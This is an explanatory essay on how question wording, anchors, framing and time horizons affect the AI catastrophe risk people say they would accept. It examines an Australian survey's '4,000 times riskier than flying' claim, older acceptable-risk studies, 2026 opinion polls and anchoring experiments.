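# How stated probabilities and framing change the AI catastrophe risk people say they would accept

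## What an acceptable-risk answer measures

Researchers sometimes ask people how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI). The highest risk a person says they would accept is their *elicited risk tolerance*. *Catastrophic risk* means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, though studies set different thresholds. *Extinction risk* is the narrower chance that no humans survive. People have begun to cite these answers in arguments about regulation. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, compared a survey of 933 Australians with expert forecasts and concluded that AI poses risks "far exceeding what the public will tolerate".

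Judging whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is acceptable requires an estimate of the risk and a figure for how much risk people would accept. Forecasters provide the estimate, and the public's figure comes from survey answers. How useful that figure is depends on what the survey question measured and whether different wording would have changed it.

### Belief, worry, tolerance and policy preference

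A *risk belief* is how likely a person thinks a harm is. Many of the percentages quoted about AI catastrophe are risk beliefs. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, reviewed forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of short-range prediction), while a sample of 912 college graduates put it at 2%. These figures don't measure how much risk the forecasters would accept, since someone who answers 3% may find that risk intolerable or may think it worth taking.

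People's worry about a risk need not match how likely they think it is. They can think extinction possible without worrying about it, or worry a great deal about something they think very unlikely. The Australian pollster Roy Morgan conflated worry and belief in 2023 when it reported that one in five Australians were "so concerned about the rise of AI" that they saw a real risk of human extinction within two decades.

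A policy preference is what a person wants governments or companies to do, such as test models, license them or pause development. It depends partly on risk tolerance, but also on cost, trust in the regulator and what other countries seem likely to do.

A hypothetical respondent, a nurse called Dana, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%. She seldom thinks about it and rates her worry at 2 out of 10. She would accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe if AI also brought cures for the diseases she sees on her ward. She opposes a national moratorium because she expects other countries to carry on and doubts that her own government would use the time well.

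Dana's answers are coherent. But a pollster who had only her worry score would conclude that she is untroubled, and one who compared her 5% estimate with her 1% limit might count her as supporting a halt that she opposes. If she reads a reassuring article and lowers her estimate to 0.5%, the risk she sees from AI falls below her limit, although the limit hasn't changed.

### From an answer to a limit

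A *risk threshold* is a probability and severity of harm above which someone must take further action or stop the activity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Developers of the most advanced AI mostly set thresholds for a model's capabilities instead, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as a proxy for risk.

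If people say they would accept a risk of at most X, one could argue that the limit should be X. This argument has democratic appeal because the people who would bear the risk get to set the limit. But regulators don't usually set limits by asking the public for a number. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mainly look at the risks people already run in activities such as driving, copy other industries, or weigh costs against benefits. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts. None of the statements suggested basing risk thresholds on the level of risk the public says it would accept, although the experts gave moderate support to public input in general.

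For the inference to work, X has to be a fact about the respondents and not an artefact of the questionnaire. At a minimum, two questions that describe the same risk should get the same answer, a requirement decision theorists call *description invariance*. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman wrote in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They ranked the assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, by how hard each would be to give up. Many theorists had already abandoned some of these assumptions, but everyone accepted invariance, which was so basic that models usually assumed it without stating it.

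Their version applies only if the person would, on reflection, recognise the two descriptions as the same problem. This qualification matters for AI surveys. Dana doesn't break the rule if she accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe for cures but refuses the same chance for better chatbots, or if she answers differently about mass death and about extinction, because those are different problems.

When people answer differently to equivalent descriptions, a survey is less useful for judging whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose half of a sample reads one wording and gives a median maximum acceptable risk of 1%, the other half reads an equivalent wording and gives 5%, and experts estimate the risk from AI at 3%. That estimate is above the first limit but below the second, and the survey provides no way to choose between them.

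In Tversky and Kahneman's main illustration, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer; they did not state a maximum acceptable risk. One group read survival figures. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. With radiation, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Another group read the same statistics expressed as deaths. Radiation was preferred by 18% of the 217 respondents who read the survival figures and 44% of the 336 who read the mortality figures. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or business students with statistical training than among clinic patients, so there is little reason to expect better-informed respondents to be unaffected by framing.

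### Anchors, frames and time horizons

An *anchor* is a number shown before or within a question that pulls answers towards itself. For example, half of a sample could first consider whether a 10% chance of AI catastrophe would be acceptable, and the other half whether 0.01% would be, before everybody names their own maximum. *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review by the psychologist Slovic, describes how the pull may arise. People who set a price on an attractive gamble seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but they adjust imprecisely, so the starting figure still influences the price. In a tolerance survey, the starting figure could be an example in the preamble or one of the percentages on the answer list.

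A *frame* is a way of describing a set of outcomes. A *gain frame* describes what is saved or won, such as "a 95% chance that humanity survives advanced AI", while a *loss frame* describes what is lost, such as "a 5% chance that it does not". Prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of such effects, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. In one of their problems, with 150 respondents, 84% chose a sure $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, but 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Their *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981) reports preference reversals for real and hypothetical money and for human lives. They also warned that the theory's usual pattern may not hold for ruinous losses. Extinction is an extreme case of such a loss, so money gambles are a poor guide to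 which way a frame would shift answers about it.

A *time horizon* is the period over which a stated probability applies. If the yearly risk is a constant *p*, the risk over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so "a 0.1% chance of AI catastrophe each year" and "a 9.5% chance over the next century" describe the same danger. The probability people accept should therefore depend on the period stated. Koessler and colleagues point out that a threshold for a shorter period should be stricter, because the period covers a smaller part of the whole risk. They suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies' business cycle, but note that a biological weapon could take several years to develop and so fall outside that period.

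Respondents fail the test when their answers do not scale with the length of the period. Someone who accepts a 1% risk for a year and a 1% risk for a century has, in the first answer, agreed to roughly a 63% risk over the century. This may not be an error, because the 63% figure assumes the same risk every year. A person who expects most of the danger to come in the next two decades treats the yearly and century wordings as different questions, unless the survey specifies how the risk is spread over time.

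Answers can depend on the method of answering as well as on the description. Slovic calls the requirement that the method make no difference "procedure invariance", and reports a road safety experiment in which it failed badly. Given a choice between two programmes, 67% of respondents took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of the choices implied by those numbers favoured the programme that saved more lives. Answering "Would you accept a 1% chance of AI catastrophe?" means making a choice, while answering "What is the highest chance you would accept?" is much closer to filling in the missing number.

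### Why these answers may be easy to move

Questions about how much catastrophic risk people would tolerate involve very small probabilities. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) describes a tendency to give improbable events too much weight relative to events of moderate probability. Because people don't value risks in strict proportion to the stated chance and outcome, rewording a question can change their answers. Respondents also have little basis for distinguishing 0.01% from 0.1%, beyond knowing that both are small.

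People also have no experience to draw on when judging this risk. A driver who reads a road-death statistic can compare it with years of driving. Mandel notes that no class of past events closely matches extinction caused by AI, and the arguments on both sides rely on loose analogies. In the forecasts he reviewed, AI experts disagreed among themselves about the extinction risk more widely than superforecasters or experts on other hazards did. Those forecasts measured how likely people think extinction is, but respondents who cannot find a comparable danger will probably also struggle to say how much of this risk they would accept.

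Respondents also have no market price against which to check their first thought, because nobody buys or sells a lower chance of human extinction. Economists met this problem when they tried to value wetlands and clean air by asking people what they would pay in an imaginary market, a method called contingent valuation. *Valuing Environmental Resources*, by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, collects criticisms of the method, including that the answers reflect intentions more than behaviour and that context biases them. In one experiment that Slovic describes, participants tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer. About 41% of them reversed their preference in this way.

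Acceptable-risk answers are also hard to interpret because whoever writes the question must choose which benefits to mention. Without any benefits, the question would hardly make sense, because respondents would have no reason to accept any risk. Koessler and colleagues treat weighing harms against benefits as the key question in setting an acceptable level. Noetel reports that half of his respondents would refuse even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Some may have thought 1% was too high, while others may have doubted that AI would deliver these benefits or not wanted the extra years, and the single percentage doesn't separate these reasons.

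The traditional assumption about preferences, as *Knowing What You Want* (2011) describes it, is that people already hold reasonably well-defined values, which careful questions can reveal without changing. The alternative is a *constructed preference*, which a person forms while answering. Hardly anyone has a maximum acceptable extinction risk in memory, so respondents must make one up from whatever the question brings to mind.

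An answer can change with the wording of the question without being arbitrary. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) argue in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people build specific preferences from more basic values. A father may be certain that his children's survival matters and that sick people deserve cures, but these values may not tell him what percentage of risk to accept. A question that emphasizes cures could then lead him to a different number than one that emphasizes deaths, even though his values stay the same.

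Practice can make such answers more consistent in some settings. Economists spent years trying to eliminate preference reversals between gambles, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Real stakes and clearer instructions did not eliminate them. By Slovic's account, the reversals finally disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People asked to name the maximum extinction risk they would accept answer only once and get no feedback.

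### What a split-ballot experiment adds

A single poll yields one figure from one wording. Its margin of error accounts for chance in who was sampled, but not for the possibility that another fair wording would have given a different result.

Comparing two polls seldom shows how much a question's wording affected the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Its belief question, about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, was adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median researcher had answered 5%, while the median audience member, before the event began, chose the range from 40% to 60%. But the audience was self-selected, the new question added a remark about "unimpeded" development, respondents chose from ranges instead of writing in a number as the researchers had, and more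 than two years had passed. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, so the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the wording.

In a *split-ballot experiment*, researchers give different wordings of the same question to randomly chosen parts of one sample on the same occasion. Random assignment spreads optimists, worriers and experts across the groups, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the wording. With 500 people in each of two groups and about half of them saying yes, chance alone will often produce a gap of several percentage points, and only a gap above about six is statistically significant at the usual 95% level. A small experiment that finds no difference may have missed a modest effect.

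Each respondent normally sees only one version of the question, so the experiment can measure how much the wording shifts answers on average but cannot identify who would have changed their answer. It also cannot show which version better reflects what people care about. If the survival wording yields a tolerance of 5% and the death wording 1%, a regulator would need another reason to prefer one figure to the other.

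## Surveys that ask how much catastrophic risk is acceptable

Researchers were asking the public how much risk is acceptable decades before they asked about AI. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from economic data, because he thought the risks a society already runs for some benefit show what it accepts. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs asked people directly. They recruited 76 volunteers through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power.

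### Thirty hazards and a multiplier

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 Americans, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Some participants first ranked the 30 items by risk of dying, and others by benefit to society. They then gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item with a risk score of 60 was judged six times as risky as the safest item.

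Participants then rated each item as "could be riskier", "presently acceptable" or "too risky". The instructions defined an acceptable level of risk as one that is "good enough", meaning that extra safety would not justify restricting or changing the activity. Participants who chose "too risky" wrote how many times safer the activity would have to be, and those who chose "could be riskier" wrote how many times riskier it could become. The researchers warned participants beforehand that this was "a difficult, if not impossible, task", and compared it to voting on a law about nuclear power or highway safety.

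The researchers calculated the acceptable level of risk by dividing the average risk score by the average multiplier. In 2013, participants who started by rating risks gave motor vehicles a score of 50 and wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 6.3. They gave pesticides a score of 31 but would have accepted somewhat more danger from them, so the acceptable level was 44.5.

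Nuclear power scored 64 for risk in 2013, second only to handguns. Participants wanted it to be 2.5 times safer if they rated risks first and 2.7 times safer if they rated benefits first. The acceptable risk score for nuclear power was therefore about 25, which is what participants gave the existing risk of school and college football.

League members in the 1970s ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites the 1978 study as finding that opponents of nuclear power thought its benefits low and its risks unacceptably great. Those opponents also expected a serious reactor accident within their lifetimes, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths, while the industry considered a major accident extremely unlikely. Someone who expects a million deaths could reject nuclear power and still have the same tolerance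 for deaths as an engineer who supports it, because they have different beliefs about how likely and how deadly an accident would be. These findings come from a narrow group of people. *Images of disaster*, an account of anti-nuclear attitudes from the same period, relied mostly on surveys at the University of Oregon and among League members in the city of Eugene, and included no sample of the general public.

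Across all 30 items, 50% of the League members' judgements in 1978 were that the activity should be safer, 40% that its risk was acceptable and 10% that it could be riskier. By 2013, 26% of judgements were that the activity should be safer and 66% that its present risk was acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the difference is more likely because many of the activities had become less dangerous, but they also note that the League was a liberal, environmentally minded group that may have set a stricter standard.

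The 1978 study is often remembered for finding that acceptable risk rose with perceived benefit, as it should if people trade one against the other. The correlations were modest, at 0.42 among participants who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits, and the 2013 replication found no such relationship. Its participants also did not demand larger safety improvements for the hazards they thought most dangerous. They gave handguns the highest risk score but, on average, asked for no change in their risk. With only 75 participants, the replication could have missed a weak relationship, but it offers little evidence that respondents reliably weigh danger against benefit when they answer such questions.

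The multipliers were also noisy. Everybody answered the same acceptability question, but participants who had first rated risks wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer, while those who had first rated benefits wanted them to be 4.7 times safer. For skiing, the multipliers were 12.1 and 7.1. Some gaps ran the other way, and Fox-Glassman and Weber found no overall difference between the groups, so chance may account for most of the gaps. Even so, a regulator using these answers to set a safety target for cars would have got quite different targets from the two groups.

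Participants also answered with a multiplier, which shows how much lower the risk would have to be than the present risk they imagined, rather than what chance of death they would accept. This works reasonably well for cars, because people can picture the present risk. An AI catastrophe has no such starting point, so "ten times safer" has no definite meaning when one respondent thinks the current danger is 10% and another thinks it is one in a million. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold of risk even for hazards far better understood than advanced AI.

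### The Australian survey of 2025

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) asked 933 Australians about catastrophic risk from AI. Its technical report is dated 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Noetel paraphrases the questions in his article rather than quoting them, so their exact meaning is open to some interpretation. He mentions biological weapons and nuclear strikes as examples of what forecasters fear, but doesn't say how many deaths would make an event a catastrophe.

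Noetel bases his comparison with flying on the finding that 94% of respondents expect AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. He also reports that 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority still supported delays of 50 years. As already mentioned, half of respondents refused to accept a 1% risk in exchange for a stable climate and 20 more years of life.

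Only the last of these comes close to eliciting a risk tolerance, because respondents were asked whether some benefit would justify a named risk. The delay result concerns a choice between two stated risks, where the smaller one requires waiting. The aviation result reflects an expectation about standards. Noetel's summary doesn't show whether respondents saw a figure for aviation risk before they answered. Some may have been thinking of inspections, licensed pilots and crash investigations rather than a number.

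Noetel uses the results to oppose Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body that wants AI-specific regulation only as a "last resort". Other answers in the survey support him more directly because they are about policy preferences. When respondents had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. The survey also found that 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. His case for regulation could rest on these answers without any claim about how much catastrophic risk Australians accept.

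### Rebuilding the "4,000 times" claim

Noetel writes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial flying by expert forecasters' estimates, and 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates. He gives three inputs: a one-in-30-million chance of death per flight, about 150 aviation deaths a year, and a catastrophic risk from AI of between 2% and 12% by 2100. The aviation figures are consistent if passengers make about 4.5 billion journeys a year.

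His image of five Dreamliners crashing every day suggests that he is comparing expected deaths per year. At about 330 people per aircraft, those crashes would kill roughly 600,000 people a year, which is 4,000 times the 150 killed in flying. Getting from a 2% risk of catastrophe to 600,000 deaths a year requires an assumption about how many people a catastrophe would kill. If it killed a tenth of the world's 8 billion people, a 2% risk would mean 16 million expected deaths. Spread over the 75 years to 2100, that is about 213,000 a year, or 1,400 times the toll from flying. If it killed everybody, the ratio would be 14,000.

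A mixture of the two gives a result close to Noetel's figure. The superforecasters in Mandel's review put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.38%. If this is part of the 2%, and the remaining 1.62% is the chance of catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, expected deaths come to about 43 million, or 580,000 a year, which is 3,900 times the aviation toll. The same method with the AI experts' figures, a 12% risk of catastrophe including a 3% risk of extinction, gives a ratio of about 28,000. Noetel doesn't set out his method in the article, so this is a reconstruction, but the results are close to both of his numbers.

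It depends on several assumptions:

- The forecasts are right, although they concern an event with no precedent.
- A catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of humanity, and the world population stays at 8 billion.
- The danger is the same in every year to 2100.
- A small chance of billions of deaths is as bad as a steady toll with the same average.
- People who want aviation-level safety mean that AI should cause no more than about 150 expected deaths a year worldwide.

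The last assumption matters most because it turns a survey answer into a limit. Other measures of aviation safety give very different ratios. For example, the risk of a single flight is one in 30 million. A 2% risk of AI catastrophe over 75 years is about 22 times that per day, 8,000 times per year (about one in 3,750) and 600,000 times over the whole period. The survey doesn't establish whether a flight should be compared with a day of living with AI, a year or the rest of the century.

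An engineer might take "aviation standards" to mean the design limit of one in a billion per flight-hour that Koessler and colleagues cite. If all the world's AI counted as one aircraft in continuous flight for 75 years, or about 657,000 hours, that limit would allow a catastrophe risk of about 0.07% by 2100. The 2% forecast would still exceed this by a factor of about 30, but that ratio is less than a hundredth of the published one.

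Slovic and colleagues objected to such comparisons in 1980, when analysts were publishing tables that equated an hour on a motorcycle with an hour of being 75 years old. They argued that such a comparison doesn't require anyone to draw a particular conclusion. It also leaves out things people care about, such as whether those exposed chose the risk, whether they have any control over it, and how many could die at once. Airline passengers choose to fly, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have no say in whether a company trains its next model. These differences don't all weaken Noetel's argument, because they could justify a stricter limit for AI than for flying, but they do mean that 150 deaths a year is not obviously the right benchmark.

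The survey's own results are also hard to reconcile with that benchmark. Half of respondents refused a 1% risk in return for large benefits, and 94% wanted aviation-level safety. If everyone who didn't refuse the 1% risk accepted it, at least 44% of the sample accepted that risk and also wanted aviation-level safety. A 1% risk of an event that kills a tenth of humanity gives each person a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, equal to the risk of 30,000 flights. Those respondents needn't be confused, because the 1% risk came with a stable climate and a longer life, while the aviation question, in Noetel's summary, came with no benefits, but they did not have in mind a fixed limit of 150 deaths a year.

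Noetel could make a simpler argument by comparing the lowest expert estimate he cites, 2%, with the 1% risk that half of his respondents would not accept. This comparison doesn't require aviation statistics or an estimate of how many people a catastrophe would kill, but both percentages must cover the same period and the same kind of event. For the median respondent, the gap between the expert estimate and the acceptable risk is then a factor of two, compared with 4,000 in the headline.

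### What the delay and benefits questions imply

Both the delay question and the benefits question require respondents to weigh catastrophic risk against something else, so in principle the answers to each show what people would give up for safety.

A person who backs the ten-year delay accepts a ten-year wait for advanced AI in exchange for removing 4.5 percentage points of risk, so a year of waiting must matter less to her than 0.45 points of risk. A person who refuses the 1% risk gives up a stable climate and 20 years of life to avoid one point. If the climate were worth nothing to her, each extra year of life would be worth less than 0.05 points. These figures don't show that people value a year nine times more highly in one question than in the other, because a year of waiting and a year of life are different goods and both figures are only upper limits. Supporters of the delay might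 have accepted it for a reduction of half a point, but they had no way to say so in their answers.

The answers are more consistent than that ratio suggests. Suppose AI would bring the benefits described in the benefits question. Someone who refuses a 1% risk for those benefits values them at less than one percentage point of risk, and would lose even less if they came ten years late. She should therefore support a ten-year delay that removes 4.5 points of risk. So the 20% who did not back the delay should come almost entirely from people who would take the 1% risk. Anyone with the individual responses could check this, which would be a fair test of whether respondents were weighing the risks or reacting to each question separately.

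Suppose that Dana, the nurse with a 1% limit from the previous section, has 40 years left to live, that a catastrophe would kill her at once, and that she cares only about her own lifespan. If she takes the bargain in the benefits question at a 1% risk, she has a 99% chance of living another 60 years, an average of 59.4 years, compared with 40 if she refuses. She should therefore accept any risk up to 33%. Refusing at 1% makes sense only if she also cares about other people or future generations, doubts that the benefits would arrive, or thinks it wrong to gamble with humanity whatever the benefit.

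Even a purely selfish Dana would join the 80% in choosing the ten-year delay. Going ahead at a 5% risk gives her an average of 57 more years, while waiting gives her about 58, even after allowing for a 3% chance that she dies during the decade and never sees the benefits. But she would reject a 50-year delay, because she would expect to die before AI could extend her life and so get 40 more years instead of 57.

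So the majority support for 50-year delays is the more surprising result. It could mean that many Australians put their descendants' survival ahead of their own longevity. Or they may not have been thinking about life extension, since Noetel's summary of the delay question doesn't mention it. The result may also reflect *scope insensitivity*, in which answers change little when the quantity in question changes a great deal. Respondents who want safer AI may agree to a delay of almost any length. Noetel gives no exact percentage for the 50-year delay, so readers can't tell how sharply support fell when the delay became five times longer.

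The two questions differ in that one asks people to give something up to reduce an existing danger, while the other asks them to accept a new danger for a reward. This could affect the answers, since the difference often matters in experiments on gains and losses. Both questions also stipulate their outcomes, so respondents didn't have to consider whether a delay would work or whether another country would carry on regardless. Dana opposes a national moratorium because other countries might not stop, yet she could say yes to a delay guaranteed to remove nine-tenths of the risk.

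### A median from five to seven answers

In an informal web poll, effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, chose the lowest probability of "doom" at which it would be unacceptable to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). The median was 1%. Only five to seven people answered, so the poll is weak support for the Australian result.

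With five answers, the median is the third-highest, so one person changing their mind can move it a long way. The answers also ranged widely, with one respondent setting the limit at 80%. Even if the five had been a random sample, there would be a one-in-16 chance that the true median fell outside the range of their answers. They were volunteers with an unusual interest in the subject, and recruiting more people like them would not make the sample representative of the public.

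In their comments, respondents disagreed about the question itself. The person who chose 80% counted a bloodless loss of human control as doom and thought that people might live well afterwards. Another participant objected that naming any ordinary percentage meant saying how much of the world's population one was willing to kill on average. About 80% of the 21 people who answered a separate question did not regard a loss of control as doom. Two people who would make the same decision about AI could give limits of 80% and 1% because they define doom differently.

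### Polls on the pace of AI in late 2026

Several larger polls appeared in September and October 2026, after a burst of public warnings. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused the companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence at the risk of human extinction. His posts drew more than 170 million views within days, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), an essay sceptical of such predictions. The heads of leading AI companies were also calling for a slowdown.

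Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Respondents chose between two positions, each with a reason. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The wording makes it hard to know what the 48% endorsed. A person might want a pause for safety without thinking that present AI is good enough, or might think it is good enough but see no danger in developing it further.

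In the same poll, 17% of respondents said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it "moderate". In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, 15 points more than the share who chose a pause, so at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. They may tolerate that risk, or they may doubt that a pause would reduce it. The verbal categories don't show what probability they had in mind.

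Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offered four options on the pace of development. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Support for a halt looks weaker in the Quinnipiac poll than in Politico's, where it was 48%. An obvious explanation is that people who want caution choose a moderate option if they have one, but these are separate polls, so the 18-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the extra options.

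Support for AI safety requirements is very high when the survey question leaves the trade-off vague. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The question didn't specify how long the slowdown would last, so respondents could imagine a month or a generation. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked only whether AI was developing too fast, about right or too slowly, without mentioning any downside to slowing it. In that poll, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). None of these figures measures how much risk respondents would accept. To infer that, a researcher would need to know how much danger each respondent saw, how much of it they thought a slower pace would remove, and what they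 expected to lose by waiting.

It is also unclear how much the warnings changed people's answers. A poll taken after a national news event has no control group, because hardly anybody in the sample has missed the news. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also appeared in a week of such warnings. The closest substitute for a control is an earlier poll with the same question. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in both March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and found little change, with 53% expecting more harm in September. That is evidence against a general shift in opinion, though views on extinction could have changed even if views on daily life did not. Concern about extinction had also been growing before the warnings, at least in Australia. Roy Morgan asked 1,413 people in October 2025 whether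 AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", and 25% said yes, compared with 20% in 2023.

A before-and-after comparison can at best show that opinion changed. Testing whether the Australians' 1% result reflects a real limit would require a split-ballot experiment. Researchers could divide the 933 respondents into three groups and offer each the same benefits, but with a catastrophic risk of 0.1%, 1% or 10%. With about 311 people in each group, a difference of more than eight percentage points between two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance. If about half refused in every group, the stated risk would have almost no effect on the answers, and the survey could equally have reported that half of Australians would refuse a 0.1% risk or that half would accept a 10% risk.

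## Experiments on the numbers shown and the response scale

If the Australians' answers turned out not to depend on the stated risk, the two likely explanations would be anchoring, where people take the stated figure as the normal size for such a risk and judge from there, and scope insensitivity, where they hardly notice its size. Psychologists and economists have studied both effects for decades, mostly with questions about facts, prices and personal safety. They have also compared *response scales*, the forms in which people give their answers, and one comparison concerned human extinction.

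### How a number pulls an answer

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the founding experiment on anchoring. The experimenters spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of each participant, then asked whether African countries made up a higher or lower percentage of United Nations members than the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

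One explanation is that people start from the number and adjust, but stop too soon. In another of the 1974 experiments, students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated too little.

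A second explanation is selective recall. Someone who considers whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 10% thinks of reasons why it might be, and those reasons are still in mind when she gives her own figure. Strack and Mussweiler (1997) tested this idea in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* by asking people to compare the height or the width of the Brandenburg Gate with a given number. The number had less effect on a later estimate of the other dimension than on one of the same dimension. If people had just been adjusting from a starting point, switching dimensions should have made little difference.

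People may also read the number as a hint from whoever wrote the question. This is more reasonable in a survey about AI than with a wheel of fortune, because respondents can reasonably assume that researchers who mention a 1% risk chose the figure for a reason. A researcher could weaken the hint by explaining that a computer picked the number at random, but the wheel experiment suggests that some of the pull toward the number would remain.

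Anchoring of factual estimates is one of the more reliable findings in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated 13 psychological effects in 36 samples, and anchoring was one of the strongest. The anchoring questions were about facts, such as the population of Chicago, whereas a question about tolerable risk has no correct answer.

Survey designers also cannot control some anchors. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned in September 2026 that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. Anyone surveyed since then may already have one of those figures in mind, and randomly assigning people to different wordings would not remove it.

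### Arbitrary levels, orderly differences

Anchors can also change how much people will pay. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay. Some students would have to make a real purchase. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 among those in the bottom fifth.

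The students ranked the products much more sensibly than they priced them. Nearly all offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. In a further experiment, participants heard an unpleasant noise and considered whether they would listen to it again, for 10 cents in one group and 50 cents in another. They then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear it for various lengths of time. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for about 60, but both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

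The researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. The first answer depends partly on an irrelevant number, and later answers are consistent with the first. If the same pattern holds for AI risk, a respondent who accepts a 5% risk of catastrophe for cures to most diseases and 1% for cheaper software might have accepted only 0.05% and 0.01% after seeing a lower starting figure. Both pairs of answers look as if the respondent weighed the benefits, so checking only whether tolerance rises with benefit would not reveal the influence of the starting figure.

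Later replications cast some doubt on these results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used the same procedure and found very weak effects on the value of common goods and none on the value of gambles. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment for *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* and got a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The finding of no effect for gambles matters most here, since accepting AI development is a kind of gamble. But those gambles had stated odds and money prizes, so participants could work out roughly what each was worth. People can't value the survival of humanity this way, and arbitrary numbers may well influence valuations more when people have nothing else to go on.

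### Extinction as a percentage and as odds

A study of risk beliefs found the largest effect of question format on answers about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes four months of discussion in which specialists and superforecasters explained their forecasts and tried to persuade each other, with little success. The forecasts Mandel reviewed came from this tournament, and his 912 college graduates were the institute's comparison group from the online panel Prolific.

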